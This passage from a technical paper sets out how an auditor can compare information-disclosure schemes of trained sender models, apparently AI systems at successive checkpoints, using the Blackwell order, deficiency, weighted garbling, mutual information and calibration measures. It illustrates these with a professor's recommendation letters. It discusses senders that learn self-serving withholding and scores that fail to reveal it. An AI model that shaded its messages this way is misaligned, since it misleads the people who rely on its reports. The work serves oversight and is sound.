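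These receivers are enough to test the order because every other receiver is a weighted sum of them. The expected payoff from any one action is a straight line in $p$. A receiver chooses the highest of these lines, so its best payoff $W(p)$ is a line whose slope increases wherever it switches actions. If it switches at $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ and the slope increases by $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, then

$$W(p) = \alpha + \beta p + \sum_i w_i \max(p - t_i,\ 0)$$

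The posteriors average to the prior under every scheme, so the expected value of $\alpha + \beta p$ doesn't depend on the scheme. The receiver's potential surplus is therefore a weighted sum of the surpluses of threshold receivers at $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, with weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$. If no threshold receiver prefers $\varphi'$ to $\varphi$, no other receiver does either.

For example, suppose a firm can also offer a trial period. The trial earns 3 with a strong student and loses 1 with a weak one, while a permanent job earns 5 or loses 3. This firm switches from rejection to a trial at $p = 1/4$ and from a trial to a permanent job at $p = 1/2$, and the slope of its expected payoff in $p$ increases by 4 at each switch. Under Cautious, threshold receivers at 1/4 and 1/2 gain 1/24 and 1/12, so this firm gains $4/24 + 4/12 = 1/2$. We can check this directly. With no letters, the firm offers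 everyone a trial and earns 1/3. Under Cautious, it offers permanent jobs to the sixth of the class with letters, rejects the rest and earns 5/6, which is 1/2 more.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) use the same result to compare sources of information. Both use "V-shaped" scoring rules, which have a kink at the belief where the decision-maker switches between two actions.

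Threshold receivers show clearly why the order can't rank Sender-optimal and Cautious. The table gives the potential surplus of each scheme at four thresholds.

| Scheme | $t = 1/10$ | $t = 1/3$ | $t = 1/2$ | $t = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1/15 | 2/9 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Half-way | 1/20 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Sender-optimal | 1/30 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

At $t = 1/2$, a Sender-optimal letter only makes the firm indifferent, so it is worth nothing to the firm. A Cautious letter guarantees a strong student and is worth 1/2. A sixth of the class gets one, for an average of 1/12 per student.

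A firm with $t = 1/10$ loses so little by hiring a weak student that it hires everybody when it has no information. It can gain only by learning whom to reject. Under Cautious, a student without a letter is still strong with probability 1/5, so the firm hires those students too and the letters make no difference. Under Sender-optimal, the students without letters are certain to be weak. The firm rejects these students, who make up a third of the class, and saves 1/10 on each.

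The two schemes give the same surplus at $t = 1/3$, the prior. Sender-optimal gives more at every positive threshold below $1/3$, and Cautious gives more at every threshold above it except $t = 1$, where neither gives any. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a medical version of the problem. The best source of information for a doctor depends on how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, so the paper recommends comparing sources across the relevant thresholds instead of giving them a single ranking.

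Sender-optimal and Cautious are both garblings of another scheme, Coin-flip, in which the professor tosses a coin for each student. On heads he reports truthfully whether the student is strong, and on tails he writes "no comment". If an assistant then changes every "no comment" to a recommendation, the result is Sender-optimal, in which all strong students and half of the weak ones get letters. If the assistant changes them to rejections instead, the result is Cautious. Coin-flip gives every receiver exactly half of what full disclosure would add, so neither Sender-optimal nor Cautious can give any receiver more than half.

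With three or more states, a single number can't describe a posterior, and two-action receivers aren't always enough to compare two schemes. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) studies weaker orders that consider only receivers with at most $k$ actions. It cites an unpublished result that, in general, these orders all differ for $k$ from 2 up to the number of states. But the auditor never needs receivers with more actions than the supposedly weaker scheme has messages. Under that scheme, a receiver needs at most one action per message, and any other actions can only help it under the supposedly stronger one.

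### Comparing senders and checkpoints

Every scheme lies between silence and full disclosure in the Blackwell order. A receiver that knows the state can generate any scheme's messages itself, and a receiver that ignores the messages it gets has the same information as under silence. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing about the sender from finding that a scheme lies above silence or below full disclosure. The order becomes useful when the auditor compares different senders or successive training checkpoints.

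Suppose a professor in training uses Half-way at one checkpoint and Sender-optimal at a later one. If each receiver responds perfectly to the scheme it faces, none is better off under the later scheme, and every receiver with a threshold between 0 and 2/3 is strictly worse off. The auditor can conclude this without knowing anything about the firms that read the letters. If the change is from Sender-optimal to Cautious, though, the auditor needs to know something about the receivers' thresholds to tell whether it helps them.

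A fall in the order doesn't prove that the sender gained, because the order doesn't depend on the sender's payoff. The moves from Half-way to Sender-optimal and from Open to Cautious are both downward, but only the first benefits the professor. The order also doesn't depend on how messages are labeled, so a scheme that recommends exactly the weak students ranks the same as Open.

The theorem covers a single receiver whose payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else learns. The two farmers who wanted to share a harvest would prefer silence to a public forecast, even though silence is a garbling of any forecast.

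Combining data from several trained senders can also hide how informative each one is. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a receiver who knows which source a message came from with one who sees only the message. It shows that the second receiver effectively faces the average of the sources' schemes, and that knowing the source is always at least as good in the Blackwell order. Lin and colleagues' professors learned opposite labels under different random seeds. If an auditor gave equal weight to one professor who sends 1 for strong students and 0 for weak ones and another who does the reverse, the average would send each label half the time for every student, and two fully informative schemes would look uninformative.

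The loss can be harder to notice when the labels agree. Suppose a Sender-optimal professor assesses half the students and a Cautious one assesses the other half, but the firm doesn't know who assessed whom. Overall, 3/4 of the strong students and 1/4 of the weak ones get letters. A student without a letter is then strong with probability 1/7, so a firm with a threshold of 1/10 hires everyone and gains nothing from the letters. If it knew who had assessed each student, it could reject the students the Sender-optimal professor gave no letter and gain 1/60 per student.

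Small errors can also break dominance. A professor might start from Sender-optimal and learn to recommend only a quarter of the weak students, but now overlook one strong student in a hundred. Most firms would call this a large improvement, but the new scheme doesn't dominate the old one. A student without a letter used to be certainly weak and now has a 0.7% chance of being strong, so a firm with a threshold below 0.7% is slightly worse off. A trained network rarely gives any message a probability of exactly zero, so an auditor who applies the strict test will often find that two checkpoints can't be ranked.

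### How large can the exception be?

Le Cam deficiency, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, measures how closely a garbling of one scheme can imitate another. The deficiency of $\varphi$ relative to $\varphi'$ is

$$\delta(\varphi, \varphi') = \min_M\ \max_s\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_n \Bigl|\sum_m \varphi(m \mid s)\,M(m,n) - \varphi'(n \mid s)\Bigr|$$

For each state, the expression after the maximum is the total variation distance between the imitation and the original, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of messages. The auditor chooses the replacement probabilities to minimize the error in the worst state. This is again a linear program, with extra variables for the absolute values and the maximum. A deficiency of 0 means that $\varphi$ dominates $\varphi'$.

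Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, builds on the standard result that, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\delta(\varphi, \varphi')$ is the most that any receiver, with any prior, could lose by getting $\varphi$ instead of $\varphi'$. The auditor has to fix a scale for the payoffs because multiplying them by a thousand would also multiply the loss by a thousand.

An assistant can best imitate Sender-optimal with Cautious letters by passing on every letter and writing letters for two thirds of the other students. This recommends 5/6 of the strong students and 2/3 of the weak ones, whereas Sender-optimal recommends all of the strong and half of the weak. Both figures are off by 1/6, so the deficiency is 1/6. A receiver loses this much by using Cautious instead of Sender-optimal if it earns 1 for each correct decision and two in three students are strong. It decides correctly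 for 5/6 of the students under Sender-optimal and for 2/3 under Cautious.

Since only one student in three is strong in the letter example, 1/6 overstates the possible loss. Wang notes that when the prior is fixed, the criterion becomes the average of the errors across states, weighted by the prior, instead of the worst error. At a prior of 1/3, this gives 1/12. The worst-hit receiver is a firm that gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1/4 from hiring a weak one. An auditor who knows how often each state occurs should use this tighter figure.

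For the professor who now overlooks one strong student in a hundred, the new scheme's deficiency relative to Sender-optimal is about 0.007, while Sender-optimal's deficiency relative to the new scheme is about 0.16. So no receiver with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose more than about 0.007 from the change, and some could gain more than twenty times as much. The auditor can therefore treat the new scheme as an improvement for nearly every purpose, although the two schemes can't be ranked by the strict order.

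The auditor can also use the deficiency to compare each scheme with full disclosure. The deficiency is 1/2 for Silent, 1/3 for both Sender-optimal and Cautious, 1/4 for Coin-flip and 1/5 for Half-way. These figures are upper bounds on a receiver's loss from withheld information, and the actual loss may be much lower.

### Guaranteeing a fraction of the value

A loss of 0.007 may be trivial for one receiver and everything another had to gain. Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, propose a relative measure. They let the assistant make some messages count for more than others before garbling them. $\varphi'$ is a weighted garbling of $\varphi$ if there are non-negative weights $\gamma(m)$ such that, for every state $s$ and message $n$,

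$$\varphi'(n \mid s) = \sum_m \gamma(m)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,M(m,n)$$

In an ordinary garbling, every weight is 1. The size $\beta$ of a weighted garbling is the smallest value that the largest weight can take. Kim and Obara prove that every receiver's potential surplus from $\varphi$ is at least $1/\beta$ of its potential surplus from $\varphi'$, and that no larger fraction holds for all receivers.

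Coin-flip and Open show the reason. Giving "no comment" a weight of 0 and the truthful reports a weight of 2 turns Coin-flip into Open, so the size is 2 and the guaranteed fraction is 1/2. Coin-flip is as good as Open whenever the coin lands heads. The coin doesn't depend on the student, and on tails the receiver can still take its default action. Kim and Obara show that every weighted garbling works this way. An event unrelated to the state occurs with probability $1/\beta$, and given that event, $\varphi$ dominates $\varphi'$.

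To calculate the size, the auditor splits each posterior of $\varphi'$ into posteriors of $\varphi$ that average to it, then divides the probability this requires at each posterior of $\varphi$ by the probability $\varphi$ gives it. A linear program finds the split that minimizes the largest ratio. The following table shows this calculation for Half-way as a weighted garbling of Coin-flip. Half-way's posterior of 0 has to stay at 0, and its posterior of 2/3 splits evenly between 1/3 and 1.

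| Posterior | Probability required by Half-way | Probability supplied by Coin-flip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/2 |

The size is 3/2 because no other split can reduce the ratio at 0. Coin-flip therefore gives every receiver at least two thirds of the surplus it would get from Half-way. Receivers with thresholds at or below 1/3 get exactly two thirds, while those with thresholds above 1/2 prefer Coin-flip.

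Half-way offers no such guarantee relative to Coin-flip. A firm with a threshold of 3/4 gains from Coin-flip but never acts on a Half-way letter, because that letter leaves only a 2/3 chance that the student is strong. In general, $\varphi$ guarantees some positive fraction if and only if every posterior of $\varphi'$ is a mixture of $\varphi$'s posteriors. With two states, the auditor can check this by comparing the highest and lowest posteriors of each scheme.

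The two graded measures can disagree sharply. The professor who overlooks one strong student in a hundred guarantees no positive fraction of the Sender-optimal surplus, because a firm with a threshold of 0.005 used to gain a little from knowing for certain that some students were weak and now gains nothing. This firm had so little to lose that it barely affects the deficiency. An auditor concerned with total harm should use the deficiency, and one who wants to know whether any type of receiver has lost most of its benefit should use the weighted garbling.

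A third way to grade the order is the dominance ratio, which Immorlica and colleagues use. It counts how many independent messages from one scheme it takes to match those from another. Suppose two Sender-optimal professors assess the same student independently. A strong student gets both letters for certain, and a weak student gets both with probability 1/4. If either letter is missing, the student is weak. Two Sender-optimal letters therefore give the firm exactly as much information as one Half-way letter, and the ratio is 2.

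No number of Cautious letters can replace a Sender-optimal one, though, because the absence of Cautious letters never proves that a student is weak. The dominance ratio has a formula when there are two states, but the problem is harder with more. Liu gives a pair of three-state schemes that meets all the conditions economists had conjectured to be sufficient for dominance with enough messages, and proves that no number of messages produces it. This measure also matters only if the receiver can get several independent messages about the same state.

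### Every single score assumes a receiver

Researchers often summarize a scheme with one number that doesn't seem to involve a receiver, most commonly mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a belief $q$ is $H(q) = -\sum_s q(s)\log_2 q(s)$ bits.

This number is the potential surplus of a particular receiver. Suppose that the receiver's action is to announce a probability $q(s)$ for each state, and that it gets $\log_2 q(s)$ when the state turns out to be $s$. This payoff is known as the logarithmic score. It rewards honest forecasts, so the receiver does best to announce its posterior $\mu$, which gives it an expected payoff of

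$$\sum_s \mu(s)\log_2 \mu(s) = -H(\mu)$$

This receiver gets $-H(\text{prior})$ under silence. Its surplus from a scheme is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors, which is the mutual information. Full disclosure leaves no uncertainty, so it gives a surplus of $H(\text{prior})$, and the receiver's recovered fraction is the mutual information divided by $H(\text{prior})$.

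Researchers have also reported an honesty score for trained senders, which is the absolute difference $|x - y|$ between the rates at which the sender recommends strong and weak students. Computing it requires neither payoffs nor a prior. But the score is also the recovered fraction of one particular receiver, the threshold receiver whose threshold equals the prior $p_0$.

To derive this, note that such a receiver is indifferent between acting and not acting under silence, so its no-information benchmark is 0. If $x \ge y$, it acts on a recommendation and expects

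$$p_0\,x\,(1-p_0) - (1-p_0)\,y\,p_0 = p_0(1-p_0)(x - y)$$

If $x < y$, a missing recommendation is the better sign, so the receiver acts when there is no recommendation and expects $p_0(1-p_0)(y-x)$. Full disclosure is the case $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and gives $p_0(1-p_0)$. Dividing the receiver's expected payoff by this value gives $|x-y|$.

The prior cancels in the formula, but it still determines which receiver the score describes. When one student in three is strong, the honesty score applies to a firm that gains twice as much from a strong student as it loses from a weak one. It does not apply to the firm in the letter example, which gains and loses equal amounts.

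| Scheme | Mutual information (bits) | As a fraction of Open | Honesty score | Firm's recovered fraction ($t = 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.918 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-way | 0.459 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sender-optimal | 0.252 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.317 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honesty score is 1/2 for both Sender-optimal and Cautious, although the firm gains nothing from Sender-optimal and half of what it could gain from Cautious. Mutual information is slightly higher for Cautious, but Sender-optimal still gets more than a quarter of the possible score. An auditor who relied on mutual information would wrongly conclude that the Sender-optimal letters were of some use to the firm.

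Writing each score in terms of threshold receivers shows what it assumes. The honesty score uses only the receiver whose threshold equals the prior. Mutual information adds up the surpluses of all threshold receivers, weighting the receiver with threshold $t$ in proportion to $1/(t(1-t))$. This weight is smallest at 1/2 and grows without limit near 0 and 1, so receivers that need to be almost certain count heavily. The variance of the posteriors, which Liang mentions as another measure of how much a scheme moves beliefs, weights all thresholds equally. By this measure, Sender-optimal scores 1/4 as much as Open, and Cautious scores 2/5 as much.

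Each of these scores is some receiver's surplus, so garbling a scheme can never raise them. If any score is lower at a new checkpoint than at the old one, the new scheme doesn't dominate the old one. But higher scores don't prove that it does. Rauh and colleagues point out that even a scheme with more mutual information under every possible prior may not dominate.

Two professors show how this can happen. The first reports truthfully on a random 60% of students and writes "no comment" about the rest. The second reports on everyone but is wrong about 10% of strong students and 10% of weak ones. If $h(p)$ is the entropy of a belief that gives one of two states probability $p$, the first provides $0.6\,h(p_0)$ bits and the second provides $h(0.8p_0 + 0.1) - h(0.1)$. The first professor provides more bits for every prior strictly between 0 and 1. At $p_0 = 1/3$, the first provides 0.55 bits and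 the second 0.48, but the firm earns 0.20 per student from the first and 0.23 from the second. The extra bits come from certainty about some students, which is worth less to this firm than a good guess about all of them.

With three states, the difference can be even larger. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the states 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The receiver has two actions, one with utility 1 in state 1 and the other with utility 1 in state 2. Its choice doesn't matter in state 0.

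| | Chance of message 0 in states 0, 1 and 2 | Mutual information (bits) | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.31 | 1/2 |
| Second scheme | 1, 1/3, 0 | 0.66 | 3/8 |

Without any message, the receiver could bet on state 1 and earn 3/8. The second scheme therefore has more than twice the mutual information of the first and is worth nothing to this receiver. Many of its bits help to identify state 0, where no decision is at stake. (Rauh and colleagues present this as a case where the second scheme has more bits under every prior. That holds as long as states 0 and 1 are equally likely, but if state 0 is impossible and the other two are equally likely, the first scheme provides 0.46 bits and the second 0.19.)

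## What can be measured when the receiver's utility is only partly known?

Most auditors know the receiver's payoffs only partly. They may know that a firm prefers strong students to weak ones, that it wants roughly even odds that a student is strong before it hires, or how common each kind of firm is. The less they know, the more measures they have to report as intervals instead of single numbers, and some of those intervals are too wide to use.

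### No knowledge of the payoffs

The Blackwell order, the deficiency and the weighted garbling cover every possible receiver, so the auditor can use them without knowing the payoffs. The recovered fraction depends on the payoffs, so the auditor can only give an interval for it. With two states, any receiver's surplus is a weighted sum of threshold receivers' surpluses, and its gain from full disclosure is a sum of their gains with the same weights. Its recovered fraction is therefore a weighted average of theirs, so the interval runs from the lowest to the highest fraction among threshold receivers.

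| Scheme | Lowest recovered fraction | Highest recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 1 |
| Half-way | 0 (thresholds of 2/3 and above) | 3/4 (thresholds up to 1/3) |
| Sender-optimal | 0 (thresholds of 1/2 and above) | 1/2 (thresholds up to 1/3) |
| Cautious | 0 (thresholds up to 1/5) | 1/2 (thresholds of 1/3 and above) |
| Coin-flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The potential surplus has no upper limit until the auditor caps the payoffs. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and one student in three is strong, a receiver can gain at most $|x-y|/3$ from the letters, which is 1/4 under Half-way and 1/6 under both Sender-optimal and Cautious. The honesty score $|x-y|$ is therefore useful here, because it is three times the largest possible surplus. The same cap limits the shortfall from full disclosure to 1/6 under Half-way and Cautious and 1/3 under Sender-optimal. A firm that earns 1 for each correct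 decision and 0 for each wrong one reaches all three shortfall limits. It has the same surplus and shortfall as the firm in the letter example.

The auditor can say nothing about the realized surplus, because a record of whom the firm hired doesn't show whether hiring them was good for the firm.

### Only the ranking of the states

Suppose the auditor knows that the firm gains more from hiring a strong student than a weak one, but not how much more. With two states, this doesn't narrow the intervals in the table, because a firm that preferred weak students would have the same potential surplus as some threshold receiver once "hire" and "reject" are swapped.

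The ranking does help to interpret the firm's hiring. If the firm hires exactly the students with letters, it does better than it would by hiring the same number at random when $x > y$, and worse when $x < y$. An auditor can use this to catch a firm that reads the letters backwards, but not to tell whether the firm does better than it would under silence, when it might hire nobody.

With three or more states, the ranking can settle comparisons that the Blackwell order leaves open. Suppose students are weak, fair or strong, in equal numbers. Professor A writes letters for the fair and strong students, and Professor B only for the fair ones. Neither scheme is a garbling of the other, and somebody who wanted to pick out the fair students would prefer B. But consider any firm that chooses between hiring and not hiring, with gains $d_1 \le d_2 \le d_3$ from the three kinds of student. Per three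 students, it earns

$$\text{A: } \max(0, d_1) + \max(0, d_2 + d_3), \qquad \text{B: } \max(0, d_2) + \max(0, d_1 + d_3)$$

If $d_1 \ge 0$, the firm hires everybody, and A and B are equal. If $d_1 < 0 \le d_2$, A gives $d_2 + d_3$, and B gives less, or the same if $d_3 = 0$. If $d_2 < 0$, A gives $\max(0, d_2+d_3)$ and B gives $\max(0, d_1+d_3)$, which is no larger because $d_1 \le d_2$. So every such firm does at least as well with A as with B.

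### A range of thresholds

Now suppose the auditor knows that the firm's threshold $t$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Every such firm rejects everybody under silence, because only a third of the students are strong. Full disclosure is worth $(1-t)/3$ to it. A Half-way letter goes to half the class and gives a posterior of 2/3, so the firm gains $\tfrac12(\tfrac23 - t)$, and its recovered fraction is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 - t\right)}{\tfrac13(1-t)} = \frac{2 - 3t}{2(1-t)}$$

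A Sender-optimal letter goes to two thirds of the class with a posterior of 1/2. It gives the firm a fraction $(1-2t)/(1-t)$ of the full-disclosure gain for $t$ up to $1/2$, and none of it for higher $t$. A Cautious letter goes to a sixth of the class with a posterior of 1, so the firm gains $(1-t)/6$, which is half of the full-disclosure gain for any $t$.

| Scheme | $t = 0.4$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.6$ | Guaranteed fraction |
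|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-way | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cautious | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sender-optimal | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who assumed $t = 1/2$ would rate Half-way and Cautious the same. Over the whole range of thresholds, Cautious guarantees every firm half of what it could gain, while Half-way guarantees only a quarter. The weak students mixed into the Half-way letters hurt a firm that is stricter than expected, but a Cautious letter is safe at any threshold. Half-way does give lenient firms more than Cautious does.

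The guarantees shouldn't replace a direct comparison. The auditor can rank Half-way and Sender-optimal even though their intervals overlap between 1/4 and 1/3, because Half-way's fraction is higher by at least 1/4 at any given threshold in the range. To find this difference, the auditor has to compare the two schemes for the same receiver and only then look for the worst case.

These bounds also hold for firms with more than two actions if they switch between actions only at beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6.

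The realized surplus is an interval too. A firm that hires everyone with a Sender-optimal letter gains 0.067 per student if its threshold is 0.4 and loses 0.067 if it is 0.6, so an auditor who knows only that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 can't say whether trusting the letters hurts the firm.

To compute the sender's share, the auditor also needs to know the professor's utility and to express both parties' utilities in a common unit. If we double the threshold receiver's payoffs, so that a firm with $t = 1/2$ gains or loses 1 as before, the professor's share ranges from 0.65 to 0.88 under Half-way and from 0.45 to 0.56 under Cautious, depending on $t$. Under Sender-optimal, it rises from 0.83 at $t = 0.4$ to 1 at $t = 0.5$. When $t$ is above 0.5, a rational firm stops hiring, so nobody gains and the share is undefined.

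### Computing the worst case

With one unknown threshold, the auditor can plot each measure and read off the extremes. With many states and actions, the auditor must find them by optimizing over a set $K$ of possible utilities. We assume that $K$ is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible utilities is also possible. The range of thresholds above is such a set.

Write $W(v)$ for what a perfect receiver with utility $v$ earns from the scheme, and $L_a(v) = \sum_s P(s)\,v(s,a)$ for what it earns by always taking action $a$. The no-information benchmark is the largest of the $L_a(v)$, so the smallest potential surplus is

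$$\min_{v \in K}\Bigl[W(v) - \max_a L_a(v)\Bigr] = \min_a\ \min_{v \in K}\bigl[W(v) - L_a(v)\bigr]$$

The payoff $W(v)$ is convex because it is a sum of maxima of linear functions, and subtracting the linear function $L_a(v)$ leaves it convex. Each inner problem therefore minimizes a convex function over a convex set, which standard solvers handle well. The auditor solves one problem for each action and takes the smallest minimum. If linear inequalities describe $K$, each problem is a linear program.

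The largest shortfall from full disclosure is harder. Full disclosure lets the receiver choose an action $f(s)$ for every state, so

$$\max_{v \in K}\bigl[V_1(v) - W(v)\bigr] = \max_f\ \max_{v \in K}\Bigl[\sum_s P(s)\,v(s,f(s)) - W(v)\Bigr]$$

Each inner problem is again easy to solve, but there is one for every way of assigning actions to states. With three actions, ten states give 59,049 assignments and twenty states give about 3.5 billion. If there are only two actions and the ranking of the states is known, the receiver acts in all states above some cut-off, so $n$ states leave only $n+1$ assignments to try instead of $2^n$.

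Checking only the extreme utilities can miss the largest shortfall. For Sender-optimal, the shortfall is $t/3$ up to $t = 1/2$ and $(1-t)/3$ above it, so it is 0.133 at both ends of the range but 0.167 in the middle.

To bound the recovered fraction, the auditor can test a candidate value $r$. The scheme guarantees at least $r$ if

$$W(v) - (1-r)\,V_0(v) - r\,V_1(v) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every } v \in K$$

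This requires solving one convex program for each pair of a default action and an assignment. The auditor can then raise or lower $r$ until the test barely succeeds. For Half-way and $r = 1/4$, the left-hand side is $1/4 - 5t/12$, which reaches zero at $t = 0.6$.

### The receiver who does not care

The smallest surplus is useless if $K$ includes a receiver whose payoff doesn't depend on its action. Every scheme, from silence to full disclosure, is worth the same to that receiver, so its surplus is 0. Since the potential surplus is never negative, the minimum over $K$ is then 0 for every scheme, including Open.

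An auditor can easily include this receiver by accident. For example, the auditor might assume that a strong student's value to the firm is between 0 and 1 and a weak student's is between -1 and 0. This set of possible utilities includes the firm for which both values are 0.

One remedy is to fix the scale of the payoffs. The threshold receivers' payoffs already have a fixed scale, because the gain from a good action and the loss from a bad one always add up to 1. With the scale fixed, a minimum surplus of 0 is informative. For example, if thresholds could be as high as 0.7, the minimum would be 0 under Half-way but 0.1 under Open, because Open gives the strictest firms useful information that Half-way doesn't.

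Using the recovered fraction instead doesn't solve the problem. It is undefined for an indifferent receiver, but receivers close to indifference still count toward the guarantee. If $K$ allows every payoff to vary a little in either direction around indifference, it contains a scaled-down copy of every possible receiver. Scaling doesn't change the fraction, so the guarantee is no better than with no knowledge of the receiver's utility. The largest shortfall avoids this problem because a receiver who loses nothing can't be the worst case.

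### A distribution over receivers

An auditor that knows how common each type of receiver is can average each measure across types to get a single number. For example, if thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the average surplus is 1/12 under both Half-way and Cautious and 1/60 under Sender-optimal, compared with 1/6 under full disclosure. Averaging surpluses across firms assumes that their payoffs are in a common unit.

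The auditor also has to choose between dividing the average surpluses and averaging the firms' fractions. The first method gives 0.50 for both Half-way and Cautious. The second gives 0.49 for Half-way and 0.50 for Cautious, because it weights a strict firm's small stake as heavily as a lenient firm's larger one. Neither method shows whether some firms gain nothing. Under Sender-optimal, half of all firms gain nothing, so the auditor should report that proportion next to the average.

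### Forecasts taken at face value

Except when measuring the realized surplus, we have so far assumed that the receiver knows the scheme. But some senders state a probability outright, and their receivers may simply believe it. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures how badly such a receiver could do when nobody knows its utility.

A forecaster gives a probability $p_i$ for each of $T$ yes-or-no events, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent believes each forecast and takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The agent's regret is the utility it would have gotten by acting on the base rate $\beta$, the share of events that happened, minus the utility it actually got. For an auditor, acting on $\beta$ is the no-information benchmark with $\beta$ as the prior, so the regret is a realized surplus with the sign reversed.

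Each agent corresponds to a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty $\ell(p,x)$ that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting its true belief. To find an agent's rule, let it act on the forecast $p$ and take the negative of its payoff when the outcome is $x$. The U-calibration error is the worst regret over all proper scoring rules with values between $-1$ and 1:

$$\text{UCal} = \sup_{\ell}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(p_i, x_i) - \ell(\beta, x_i)\bigr]$$

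If it is small compared with $T$, no agent with bounded payoffs loses much on average by trusting the forecasts.

With two outcomes, the auditor doesn't have to search through all scoring rules. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the worst regret over V-shaped rules, which correspond to threshold receivers with doubled payoffs, is at least half of the U-calibration error and never more than all of it. For a threshold $t$ at or above the base rate, the receiver's average loss from trusting the forecasts is

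$$(1-\beta)\,t\,\Pr[p > t \mid x = 0] \;-\; \beta\,(1-t)\,\Pr[p > t \mid x = 1]$$

The first term is the loss from acting when the event doesn't happen, and the second is the gain from acting when it does. A matching formula covers thresholds below the base rate, where a trusting receiver can lose by failing to act.

If a professor uses Half-way but writes "certainly strong" in every letter and "certainly weak" about everybody else, a trusting firm with a threshold $t$ above 1/3 loses $t/2 - 1/3$ per student. This loss is negative for thresholds below 2/3, so those firms gain. A firm with a threshold of 0.9 loses about 0.12, and the loss approaches 1/6 as the threshold approaches 1. No firm would lose if the professor wrote "two chances in three" instead of "certainly strong".

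The Brier score, a common scoring rule, wouldn't reveal the problem. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The overconfident professor is wrong about a sixth of the class and scores 0.167, while always forecasting the base rate of 1/3 scores 0.222. The professor gets the better score, even though the strict firm would be better off ignoring him.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which half of the events happen and the forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right four times in five. These forecasts beat the base rate on the Brier score (0.20 versus 0.25, where lower is better), but an agent offered bets at nine to one earns 0.3 per round by following them and 0.4 by following the base rate. They also prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, there are forecasts that score as well as the base rate but leave some agent worse off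 by a fixed amount per round than if it had followed the base rate.

Ordinary calibration protects every agent. It requires that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. An agent's regret is at most four times the total calibration error. But agents can also avoid regret without calibration. Suppose an event happens every day in the first half of a record and never in the second half, and a forecaster always announces the running average. Throughout the second half, it forecasts a probability of at least 50% for an event that never happens. Over a long record, though, no threshold receiver does worse than it would have with the overall base rate, so the U-calibration error is close to zero compared with $T$.

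This example shows a weakness of U-calibration for auditing, since it ignores swap regret. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any substantially miscalibrated record leaves some agent with high swap regret. They suggest insisting on ordinary calibration when somebody who cares what the agent does controls the events. A learned sender doesn't control the state, but it controls which forecast goes with which state, so the same caution seems right.

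U-calibration also can't detect withholding. A professor who gives the base rate, "one in three", for everybody has an error of zero, the same as one who accurately discloses everything. The measure is also meaningless for a network that emits only the symbol 0 or 1. An auditor could translate each symbol into the posterior it induces, but the resulting forecasts would be calibrated by construction.

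The worst-case receiver also may not exist. If the auditor knows that thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it should take the worst case over that range only. Every firm in that range gains at least 1/30 per student by trusting the Half-way letters, even though they are overconfident.

With more than two outcomes, checking each outcome separately is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts of three outcomes that are perfectly calibrated for each outcome separately but make one agent lose a third of a unit per round. The auditor can still compute the error in polynomial time by solving for the penalties for each combination of forecast and outcome, with properness written as a set of linear inequalities. Computing the largest shortfall required going through a list of assignments, but this computation does not, because a trusting agent's response depends only on the forecast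 and the search covers every possible agent.

A forecaster can achieve a low U-calibration error without seeing the outcomes in advance. The original algorithm for two outcomes keeps the expected error to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, the June 2026 sequel by Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, shows that earlier algorithms also incur regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on easy scoring rules such as squared error, where $\log T$ is possible. For example, even if the event never happens, the original algorithm forecasts it with certainty at least about one time in eight for roughly the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds. The new algorithm adds noise to the historical average that shrinks as the record grows. Its regret is of order $\log T$ on smooth rules and close to $\sqrt{T}$ on all bounded ones.

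These results are about building forecasters, but an auditor can also use them as a benchmark. Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, or 1% of the number of rounds. If a sender sees the state and its error still grows in proportion to $T$, then for some receiver it is less safe to trust than an algorithm that sees only past outcomes. Frongillo and colleagues compare the forecaster with the best fixed prediction, so low regret doesn't show that the forecasts were informative.

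### Senders who don't know the utility either

Another group of papers studies how a sender should persuade a receiver whose utility it doesn't know. They protect the sender's payoff, although they sound as if they offer receivers some protection.

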